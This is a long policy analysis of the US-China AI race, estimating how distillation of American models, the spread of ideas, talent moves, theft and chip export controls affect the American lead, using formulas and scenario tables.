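Outsiders cannot inspect the traffic records behind most of these claims. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported chip controls, so it benefits if people believe that Chinese progress depends on American models. OpenAI linked the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Shortly after Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether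 Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Some independent support came in August, when eight researchers from seven institutions published a paper that implicated Moonshot's models and GLM-5.2 in using hidden reasoning from American models, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*.

Several American companies, three agencies and outside researchers have described similar methods, so large-scale distillation almost certainly happened. How much it contributed to Chinese progress is much less certain.

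### One cause among several

The three US agencies say distillation is central to these companies' strategy. Analysts told Osmonbekov that Chinese progress also comes from the companies learning to do more with less computing power.

One of these analysts, Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group, said that Chinese developers had found a form of attention, the part of a model that relates each piece of text to all the others, that needs less computation. He said their methods cut its complexity by a factor of ten, and that a shortage of chips had pushed them to look for such savings. This explains how they can train and run large models at low cost, but not how the models learned to reason or use tools, the skills Anthropic says the distillers targeted. A company can use both efficient attention and distillation, and the savings from one make the other easier to afford.

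A direct test of how much distillation helps would compare two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with outputs from American models and one without. No developer has published such a comparison. The nearest substitute is to look at what happened when American developers made their models harder to copy.

Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, two people told Reuters. One of them said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, as The Business Times reported. Z.AI still hoped to finish training the model and release it by the end of the year, until the November rule on remote access threatened to delay it to early 2027 or later. The delay before that rule took effect was therefore about a month, and safeguards caused only part of it. In the meantime, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4. The company says a new design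 lets this model match others three or four times its size, which suggests that its own research continued.

Safeguards also slowed Moonshot's work, according to a person familiar with the company cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot reportedly responded by distilling other American models.

These delays suggest a lower limit of about a month for the whole effect, since the safeguards were leaky and Chinese developers could still reach good teacher models. A complete cutoff would presumably delay them more. For an upper limit, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. That would add six to 18 months to today's lead of about six months. Anthropic did not say how much each measure would contribute. If stopping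 distillation accounted for a third of the gain, it would add two to six months, and Anthropic has reason to choose a high figure. The forecast of a nine-month lag that Ahmed reported in November implies a smaller effect, about three months from tighter chip controls and the distillation crackdown together.

Distillation may erase one to six months of the lead, with the lower half of that range more likely, though this estimate is a judgement based on thin evidence. Without distillation, the best Chinese models might now be seven to 12 months behind instead of about six.

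### The limits of copying

A student model can learn only from a teacher it can query, and Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had never opened to the public. Partial restrictions also help. Z.AI tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the model's safeguards made the results worse. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. Like Moonshot's move to Google and Meta, this shows that the useful teacher is the best American model that any company leaves poorly protected, so one careful company can do little alone.

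The student also needs computing power of its own, mainly for the work that comes before distillation. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens of usable text, a generous assumption, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 1% of the 30 trillion in the training run described earlier. Training on them would take 10,000 H200 chips a day. The 760 or so chips that a Chinese company can still rent at one site abroad without a licence could do it in two weeks, but they would need nearly four years to train the underlying model. A follower also needs chips for any reinforcement learning it adds afterwards and for serving its customers.

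Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation. This is true for training the underlying model and for later reinforcement learning, but the argument is weaker for the copying itself. Training on the copied text takes comparatively few chips, and the American developer's chips produce that text, so the distiller benefits from computing power it could not buy.

Distillation alone also tends to preserve a lag instead of reversing it. If a follower made progress only by copying, its lag would have three parts:

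lag = w + d + s/g

Here w is how long the leader keeps a new model to itself, and d is how long the follower needs to collect outputs, train on them and release the result. The student also loses some capability in the copying, and s is that loss in points on Epoch's index. The leader gains g points each month.

If a leader uses a model internally for six weeks before releasing it, a follower needs three months (d) to copy it, the copy loses two points, and the frontier advances 1.2 points a month, the lag is 1.5 + 3 + 1.7, or about 6.2 months. These inputs are illustrative, so the result's closeness to the measured lag is not evidence that copying explains that lag. The formula shows why even a skilled copier stays behind. It can shorten d with practice. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, for example, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24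 hours. But d cannot fall to zero, and the leader will have advanced by the time the copy is ready.

When the leader progresses faster, the follower trails by fewer months but by more capability. If the leader's progress doubles to 2.4 points a month, the lag falls to about 5.3 months, because the leader takes less time to gain the two points lost in copying. The capability gap, however, grows from about seven points to almost 13. If the leader slows down, the lag in months grows but the capability gap shrinks, which matters to anyone who hopes to use a lead to work on safety.

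Real followers do more than copy, so they can sometimes pass their teachers. They can learn from several models and combine their strengths. They can train on only a teacher's successful attempts, which are better than its average work. They can also add their own reinforcement learning, starting from a much higher level than they could have reached alone. Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding in July shows that a follower can lead in a particular skill. To lead overall, a follower would have to discover things it couldn't learn from any teacher, which requires the experiments and chips that distillation had let it do without.

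### Keeping the best models internal

The surest defence against distillation is not to sell the model. In the example above, if the leader kept each model internal for six months instead of six weeks, a follower that relied on copying would be almost 11 months behind instead of about six months. The delay would set a real follower back less, because it could keep improving by other means. The extra lead disappears if another American developer releases a model that is nearly as good.

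Withholding a model to delay distillation reduces the leader's revenue. New models replace old ones every few months, so a model kept secret for six months could miss most of the period in which customers would pay extra for it. Developers need that income to buy the chips that keep them ahead. A company that withholds its models while its American rivals sell theirs may lose customers and still fail to protect the national lead, since Chinese developers can distil the rivals' models. No company has much reason to go first, and an agreement among them to hold models back could break competition law.

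Secrecy also delays the model's benefits. Firefox's developers, among the few given access to Claude Mythos Preview, used it to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A limited release like this keeps some of the benefit and gives distillers fewer ways to reach the model. But it leaves out most hospitals, small software firms and foreign allies, which also have security flaws to fix, and it gives outside researchers less chance to find the model's faults.

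Developers have mostly kept selling access to their models while making them harder to copy. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and Anthropic can require suspicious users to prove their identity. The three US agencies went further, suggesting that companies subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A distiller who trained on such answers would build a worse model without knowing why. An honest customer whom the company wrongly suspected would get the same degraded answers, and might use them to write software or check a contract.

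## How fast do papers, people and theft carry ideas to a rival?

Distillation lets a rival copy what a model can do. The rival can also learn how the leader trains its models, through published papers, product launches, job moves and theft. The idea delay is the time from when a leader discovers a better training method to when a follower uses it. For important methods it is probably three to 12 months, with six as a reasonable central guess.

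The delay matters because better methods can make up for having fewer chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a follower using six-month-old methods needs about 1.7 times as much computing power as the leader for the same result, and one using year-old methods needs about 2.8 times as much. Both figures are well below the sixfold to twelvefold compute gap that Rhodium Group projects for 2027.

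### What American developers still publish

American developers used to publish most of their important methods. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size and the make-up of its training data in a 2020 paper. It left both out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, along with the training method, citing competition and safety. Google DeepMind kept publishing more than its rivals, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

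The companies still publish safety research, test results and accounts of what their new models can do. Rivals learn from these that someone has built such a model, but not how to build it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first had done it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) makes a similar point about Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced in April that the model could find serious flaws in widely used software, it warned the people who had to fix them and also let competitors know that such a model was possible.

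### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Reasoning models are the best-documented case of an idea spreading. OpenAI trained the first one, o1, with reinforcement learning. An early version called Q* existed by November 2023, ten months before o1 came out, according to *How useful is the information you get*, an essay by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It hid the model's raw reasoning and published no recipe, but it did say that large-scale reinforcement learning had produced the model, and it showed that results improved with more training and more time to think. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks later. It released R1, with a detailed paper, on 20 January 2025. The length of the delay depends on when the count starts:

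| Start of the count | To DeepSeek's preview (20 November 2024) | To R1 (20 January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Q* exists (November 2023) | 12 months | 14 months |
| OpenAI previews o1 (12 September 2024) | 2 months | 4 months |
| OpenAI releases the full o1 (5 December 2024) | Already out | 1.5 months |

A 2025 City Journal article said DeepSeek had replicated o1 in just a month, which is roughly right only if the count starts in December. The idea delay starts at discovery, so the best estimate is about a year, from November 2023 to DeepSeek's preview. The true delay could be shorter, since DeepSeek must have been using the method for some time before the preview, or longer, since OpenAI may have had the main idea before November 2023.

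DeepSeek had also done relevant work of its own. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, it published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power, and used it to train a mathematics model. OpenAI's announcement may have mainly shown DeepSeek which of its own projects to expand. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a forum post, uses the term "multiple discovery" for two groups reaching the same idea independently, often because they build on the same earlier work. This happens among American developers too. Buck and Anders write that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws show how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data.

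In a more recent case, a rival took four and a half months to release a model using a method that its inventor had fully explained. On 29 September 2025 DeepSeek published a method called sparse attention, in which a model picks out the most relevant earlier words instead of comparing each new word with all of them. Z.AI built the method into GLM-5, released on 11 February 2026. Z.AI didn't have to guess or steal anything, so it presumably spent most of those months testing the method, training the model and preparing the release.

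GLM-5 also came out within a week of Claude Opus 4.6, and many users thought the two models were comparable, according to Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. Nobody can train a frontier model in a week, so Z.AI must have done nearly all the work before it saw Opus 4.6. The gap between two release dates is therefore a poor measure of how fast one company copies another.

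### Ideas that travel the other way

American developers also use Chinese methods. Microsoft and Nvidia trained reasoning models with DeepSeek's GRPO method in 2025. DeepSeek has also published multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) point out in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that many American start-ups build directly on Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen models.

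Ideas flow in both directions, which limits how much copying can help a follower. Epoch AI argues that a tenfold compute gap is still a tenfold gap if both sides use the same method. Chinese developers gain ground only if they get American ideas sooner, or use them better, than American developers get or use Chinese ideas. American developers probably get the other side's ideas sooner, because Chinese companies publish so much.

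### Researchers who move

Two studies seem to conflict on whether Chinese researchers take American training home. Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment, traced 100 researchers with first degrees from China who were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at a leading AI conference that year. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, at the Hoover Institution, studied the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. In a June 2026 update, they found that 70% of those who had moved between countries ended up in China.

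The results differ because the studies sampled different people. Carnegie started with people in the United States and counted how many left. Hoover started with people who had written a Chinese company's papers, most of whom would naturally live in China. Hoover's more useful finding is that 145 of the 271 authors with known careers had never worked or studied outside China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart's original 2025 study, found that only 24% had American ties and that most of those had spent just one year in the country. A year at an American university teaches valuable skills but doesn't give anyone access to OpenAI's secrets.

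A few of the people who leave matter a great deal. One of Carnegie's ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot. Chinese companies have also hired directly from leading American developers. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and that December Tencent named Yao Shunyu, previously at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Such moves are legal, and these researchers bring both particular methods and a sense of which experiments are worth running.

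More researchers are returning to China (Liu 2026, *The returnees*), and fewer are leaving. In 2022, 46.4% of top AI researchers worked in the United States and 27.1% in China. By 2025 China had moved ahead, with 40.6% to America's 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, which cites the think tank Carnegie China. Researchers who stay in China don't bring Chinese companies American secrets, but they help those companies invent methods and understand other people's more quickly.

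China and the United States have both made it harder for AI researchers to move. Chinese AI specialists, and now their families, need approval to travel abroad, according to Antipov's *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома. Ограничения на выезд распространили на семьи* (2026). The Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Even so, in 2025 there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every one researcher who had moved the other way.

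Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who consulted 20 experts, note that some of the most valuable methods fit into a few sentences. An employee could memorise them for a new employer or let them slip at a party. Others, such as a complete training system, run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A departing researcher could describe how such a system works, but the new employer would have to rebuild it.

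Buck and Anders guess that working inside a leading AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Their guess is for a well-connected American outsider who wants to make AI safer, and inside knowledge could be worth more to a developer in Beijing. They consider training methods the least important kind of inside knowledge, partly because open-weight models are so close behind. But they also say that distillation makes the followers' methods look better than they are.

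### Stolen secrets and stolen models

The best-known theft case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He founded an AI company in China while still at Google and told investors that it could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

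A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge upheld the theft counts but found too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government, and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing. The case shows that an employee could copy secrets for almost a year, but there is no public sign that the secrets helped anyone build a better model.

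Hackers have taken ideas too. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and copied details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

There is no publicly confirmed case of China stealing the weights (parameters) of a leading American model, though a capable government could probably do it. Reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights, according to a December Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and most employees who try to steal weights. Level 4 is meant to stop a leading intelligence agency's year-long operation with about 100 specialists and a $10 million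 budget.

A rival that steals a model's weights can run the model at once and train it further. Its lag drops to the age of the stolen model, then grows again as the leader improves. It still needs chips to run the model, so compute denial limits how widely it can use what it stole. A rival that steals a method gets no working model but can use the method in every later generation of models. Weights are also harder to take unnoticed than a method, which a person can memorize. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 3 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

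Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that coming breakthroughs in methods would soon be worth more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He expected American companies to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed without a public case, but a stolen method leaves little evidence. A company that stole it may build a model very similar to that of a company that worked it out independently. Aschenbrenner seems to overstate the value of breakthroughs relative to chips, unless methods are now improving much faster than before. At the historical pace, a follower would have to miss more than two years of new methods to be as badly off as one with a tenth of the leader's computing power.

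### Knowing a method and making it work

Trade secrets leaked quickly long before AI. In a survey of 100 American firms published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found longer delays by tracking citations. Science typically took 3.3 years to pass between firms, and technology took 4.8. Researchers often know about work long before they cite it, so Mansfield's figures are a better guide to leaks. But he measured when rivals had the information, and they would have needed more time to use it.

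Getting hold of an idea may be easier than using it. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release would need to train another model, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The developer would also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.AI spend much more on computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so other companies' ideas haven't removed the need for their own research. Some of the missing knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by working together and rarely write it down. An analyst quoted in CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) said this "tacit layer" is what stops spreading when researchers stop moving.

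These obstacles rule out instant copying, but followers have often overcome them within six months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in seven months with little published information to work from. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan. Once one of them gets a method working and publishes it, the others can skip much of the trial and error.

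### A range for the idea delay

A follower must wait while the leader keeps a method private, and then needs time to put it to use. The private period has varied. OpenAI had its reasoning method for at least ten months before releasing o1, while Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Buck and Anders think competition has made companies release models sooner. In the cases above, followers took two to seven months after a release or a paper to put the method to use.

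The delay is three to four months when a company keeps a method private only briefly and a rival follows quickly, but it can exceed a year when the company keeps the method private for longer. For most important methods, the delay should fall between three and 12 months. The known cases are biased toward short delays, though, because they include only methods that got out, and a company may have kept others secret for years.

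*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) offers a way to use such an estimate in a model of the race. It assumes that the spread of ideas closes a fixed share, δ, of the capability gap each month. If nothing else changed, a one-time advantage would shrink like this:

advantage left after t months = initial advantage × e^(−δt)

The average delay is then 1/δ months. A six-month delay means δ is about 0.17, so half the advantage would be gone in roughly four months. With a 12-month delay, losing half would take more than eight months.

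Policy can slow some channels more than others. The times below for job moves and theft are assumptions based on how long followers need to test a method and train a model.

| Channel | Time until a follower benefits | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | 3 to 5 months after publication | Delaying papers |
| Product released without its method | 2 to 7 months after release | Holding back products |
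| Researcher who changes employer | 3 to 6 months after the move | Persuading researchers to stay |
| Stolen method | 3 to 6 months after the theft | Tighter security, at a high price |
| Stolen weights | Days or weeks, for that model | Tighter security |
| Independent discovery | Varies | Fewer chips for experiments |

Governments can do most to prevent the theft of weights, because a company can keep them on a few well-guarded servers. Methods are harder to protect because they are spread across code, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that protecting them from a leading intelligence agency might require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. These measures would slow the company's own work. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) found that openness speeds up research. Periods when participants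 could see the current best solution produced about 2.3 times as many record-setting results as periods when they could not.

Restrictions based on nationality are especially risky for the leader. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 27% of the top researchers at American institutions in 2019 had earned their first degrees in China, and 31% in the United States. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Making it easier for foreign researchers to stay would keep more knowledge in the country, with fewer drawbacks.

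The delay before ideas reach a rival may grow even without new rules. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only 20% expected a public release. A Chinese developer could still make the same discovery independently, even under complete secrecy, but would need chips to run the experiments. Compute denial can therefore lengthen this delay as well as limit the size of the models that China trains.

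## How many months of lead does denying chips buy, and how long do they last?

Doubling the compute gap between the United States and China adds about three months to the American lead, if computing power and training methods keep improving at recent rates. Strict enforcement of the chip controls could double the gap in 2027. By 2030, strict enforcement might make the lead two to six months longer than a looser policy would, depending mainly on how many AI chips China can make.

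### From a compute gap to a lag

Developers improve their models by using more computing power and by finding better methods. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A developer with 10,000 chips has as much effective compute as a rival with 20,000 chips if its methods are twice as efficient.

Suppose the leader has R times the follower's computing power, and the follower uses methods that the leader discovered d years ago. Each year, computing power grows by a factor of g on both sides, and methods become a times as efficient. The follower's methods are therefore a^d times less efficient than the leader's, and the leader has R × a^d times as much effective compute. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor of g × a each year, so it reaches the leader's present level after T years, where

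(g × a)^T = R × a^d

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the lag in years:

T = (ln R + d·ln a) / (ln g + ln a)

This formula is original arithmetic, not a published forecast, and it needs two growth rates. For g, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the computing power needed for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. For a, the rate at which methods improve, the calculations below assume 3-fold a year, slightly above the historical pace of 2.8-fold in RAND's study of algorithmic secrets. Methods may be improving faster now.

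With these values, effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year. If the compute gap is sixfold and ideas spread instantly, the lag is ln 6 / ln 12.6, or 0.71 years, which is about 8.5 months. Other combinations give these lags, in months:

| Compute gap | No idea delay | Six-month idea delay | One-year idea delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 10.4 |
| 6 to 1 | 8.5 | 11.1 | 13.7 |
| 12 to 1 | 11.8 | 14.4 | 17.0 |
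| 25 to 1 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| 100 to 1 | 21.8 | 24.4 | 27.0 |

Each doubling of the gap in computing power adds 3.3 months of lead, whether the ratio goes from 3 to 6 or from 50 to 100, so denial has sharply diminishing returns. A country that has already cut its rival to a twelfth of its own computing power must cut it to a twenty-fourth to gain the next 3.3 months. Keeping methods secret for six months adds 2.6 months of lead, almost as much as doubling the gap.

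The length of the lead also depends on the pace of progress. If computing power for training grew only threefold a year, a twelvefold gap would give a lead of 13.6 months instead of 11.8. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, perhaps because AI was doing much of the research, the same gap would give a lead of only eight months, though the leader's model would improve far more each month.

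### Why the measured lead is shorter

The formula overstates the present lead. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang, puts American developers six to nine months ahead with roughly seven times China's computing power. For a sevenfold gap, the formula gives 9.2 months with no idea delay and 11.8 with a six-month delay. Tests of the models themselves suggest a lead of only about six months. The formula leaves out several things that could explain the difference:

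- Many companies share each country's computing power, and each company divides its part among training, experiments and customers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power, but that a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The first ratio is worth 10.4 months in the formula and the second 5.9.
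- Distillation probably takes one to six months off the lag.
- Chinese developers may get more out of each chip, as analysts told Osmonbekov. If their own methods needed half as much computing power as American ones, that would cancel a doubling of the compute gap. Anthropic replies that finding such methods also takes chips, because researchers have to run experiments.
- Chip counts make Huawei's products look better than they are, which makes the formula's lag too short. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

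The formula also assumes a constant compute gap. If Chinese computing power grew half as fast as American, so that a sixfold gap became twelvefold over a year, China would need almost 12 months to match today's best American model instead of 8.5. Tighter controls therefore lengthen the forward-looking lag immediately, but the backward-looking lag that testers measure takes about a year to increase by the same amount.

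Most of these omissions distort the formula's total lag more than the change in it. If companies on both sides keep dividing their chips in the same proportions, doubling the national gap also doubles the gap between the leading developers. Adding the formula's 3.3-month increase to the measured lead of about six months is therefore safer than using its totals. The result, a little over nine months, is close to the nine-month lag Ahmed reported as a possibility in November. The increase would be smaller if Chinese developers kept pace mainly by copying, since copying takes few chips.

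### Strict and loose policies compared

On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group published two scenarios for American policy. In the transactional one, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through the large US cloud companies. In the strict one, the administration and Congress enforce controls on remote access and smuggling, and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Each scenario has two outcomes for 2030, depending on how far China expands its own chip production. The months of lead below come from the formula with the idea delay set to zero.

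| US policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Lead in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Lead in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7 to 1 | 9.2 months | 5 to 1 | 7.6 months |
| Transactional | Strong | 7 to 1 | 9.2 months | 3 to 1 | 5.2 months |
| Strict | Weak | 12 to 1 | 11.8 months | 17 to 1 | 13.4 months |
| Strict | Strong | 12 to 1 | 11.8 months | 5 to 1 | 7.6 months |

Strict enforcement adds about 2.5 months to the lead in 2027 compared with the transactional policy. By 2030 it adds almost six months if Chinese chip production stays weak, but only about 2.5 if production is strong. The idea delay doesn't affect these gains because it adds the same number of months under both policies.

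The strict policy with strong Chinese production ends at the same fivefold gap as the transactional policy with weak production. If strict controls caused the strong Chinese production, they would leave the gap no wider in 2030 than the transactional policy would. Rhodium Group thinks the United States will most likely muddle along between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will keep it from committing to either.

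Denial explains only part of the present gap, because American companies also spend more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put Chinese companies' spending on AI chips in 2025 at about a quarter of American companies'. It tentatively estimated that export controls had made computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese firms. If the same budget had bought 1.6 times as much computing power, the formula's lag would have been 2.2 months shorter. That is the most direct estimate of the controls' effect by then, but it is probably too low. McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies invest only a seventh as much as American ones mainly because they cannot get the chips, so without controls they would presumably have spent more, as well as paid less for the same computing power.

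### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

In May 2026, Anthropic thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible if the United States stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls, which implies a much larger gain. In the company's favourable scenario for 2028, American developers release models with major new abilities that year, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Besides stopping distillation, the United States would have to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad and tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment.

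Anthropic gave no calculation for the range, but it cited a study that found tighter restrictions would leave America with roughly 11 times the computing power of China's AI sector. Under the formula, an elevenfold gap gives a lead of 11.4 months if ideas spread instantly and 16.6 months if they take a year to spread. A 24-month lead would require a gap of about 160 to 1 if ideas spread instantly, or 53 to 1 if they take a year. Rhodium Group's widest gap, 17 to 1 in 2030, is much smaller than either.

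Starting from today's measured lead of six months gives a similar answer. Doubling the compute gap would add 3.3 months and ending distillation one to six, for a total of 10 to 15 months. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if both policies work, but the upper end needs some other source of lead. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds, because a developer with more chips finds better methods sooner and, increasingly, has AI models to help with the research. The formula leaves this out, since it uses the same rate of improvement for the leader's methods however large the leader's advantage becomes.

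### A slower release schedule

The Chinese developer Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times.

If a developer releases models less often but each is still as far behind at release, its average lag grows by half the added interval. Suppose each new model is four months behind the American frontier when it comes out. With a release every six months, the developer's lag grows from four months to ten before the next model arrives, and averages seven. With a release every 12 months, it grows from four to 16 and averages ten. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average lag and six to the maximum. If the new models also came out further behind, the lag would increase by more.

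China's overall lag would grow less than Moonshot's, because another company could release a better model while Moonshot was still training its own. Moonshot's forecast also describes the worst case, since BIS can still license remote access under its November rule. But the rule has already affected the market. *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), cites Korean press reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data-centre operators that had signed up Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

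### How many chips China can make

As long as the compute gap holds steady, the United States gets each new capability the same number of months earlier. How long that continues depends largely on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are weaker, Epoch converts both totals into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. By that measure, Huawei will make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, a ratio of about 1 to 25. In an article for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, that Huawei's output will be 1% to 2% of American production.

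The national compute gap is much narrower than 25 to 1, because besides Huawei's current output, Chinese companies use imported, smuggled and rented chips, chips from earlier years, and chips from other Chinese designers. If they ever had to rely on Huawei alone, at its current share of output, they would be 15 months behind by the formula, even if new ideas reached them without delay.

Memory is currently Huawei's tightest limit. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed next to the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. Chinese firms built up more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will contain Chinese-made HBM. Half of the 1.5 million will use slower memory, which suits only some of the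 work of running a model.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. Nvidia's suppliers are growing too, and each new generation of Nvidia chips does more with the memory it has. Epoch's projections show how little even large increases in China's memory supply would change:

| Case | Huawei's output, in H100 equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Under 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output |
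| 2028, Chinese-made HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% of Nvidia's 2028 output |
| 2028, adding ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% of Nvidia's 2028 output |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The third case would require smuggling more than $40 billion of memory, which Epoch considers implausible. The fourth understates Nvidia's lead because it compares Huawei's 2030 output with Nvidia's likely output in 2028. These figures suggest that it would be hard for China to narrow the gap to fivefold by 2030, as in Rhodium Group's strict scenario, unless other Chinese designers make up much of the difference. The figures have wide error ranges, but even at the extremes Nvidia's output stays more than 20 times Huawei's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM.

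Lithography becomes the tighter limit as memory grows less scarce. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slow and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage through 2030 and thinks China's own advanced lithography machines probably won't arrive until after that.

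Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking one layer of circuits on top of another. It is starting with phone chips, which are small. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, so if 70% of phone chips of 137 square millimetres work, only about 12% of AI chips of 800 square millimetres would work at the same defect rate. A stack needs two working layers, so about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only 1% or so of the stacked AI chips. Huawei does not plan a stacked AI chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship one with finer circuits.

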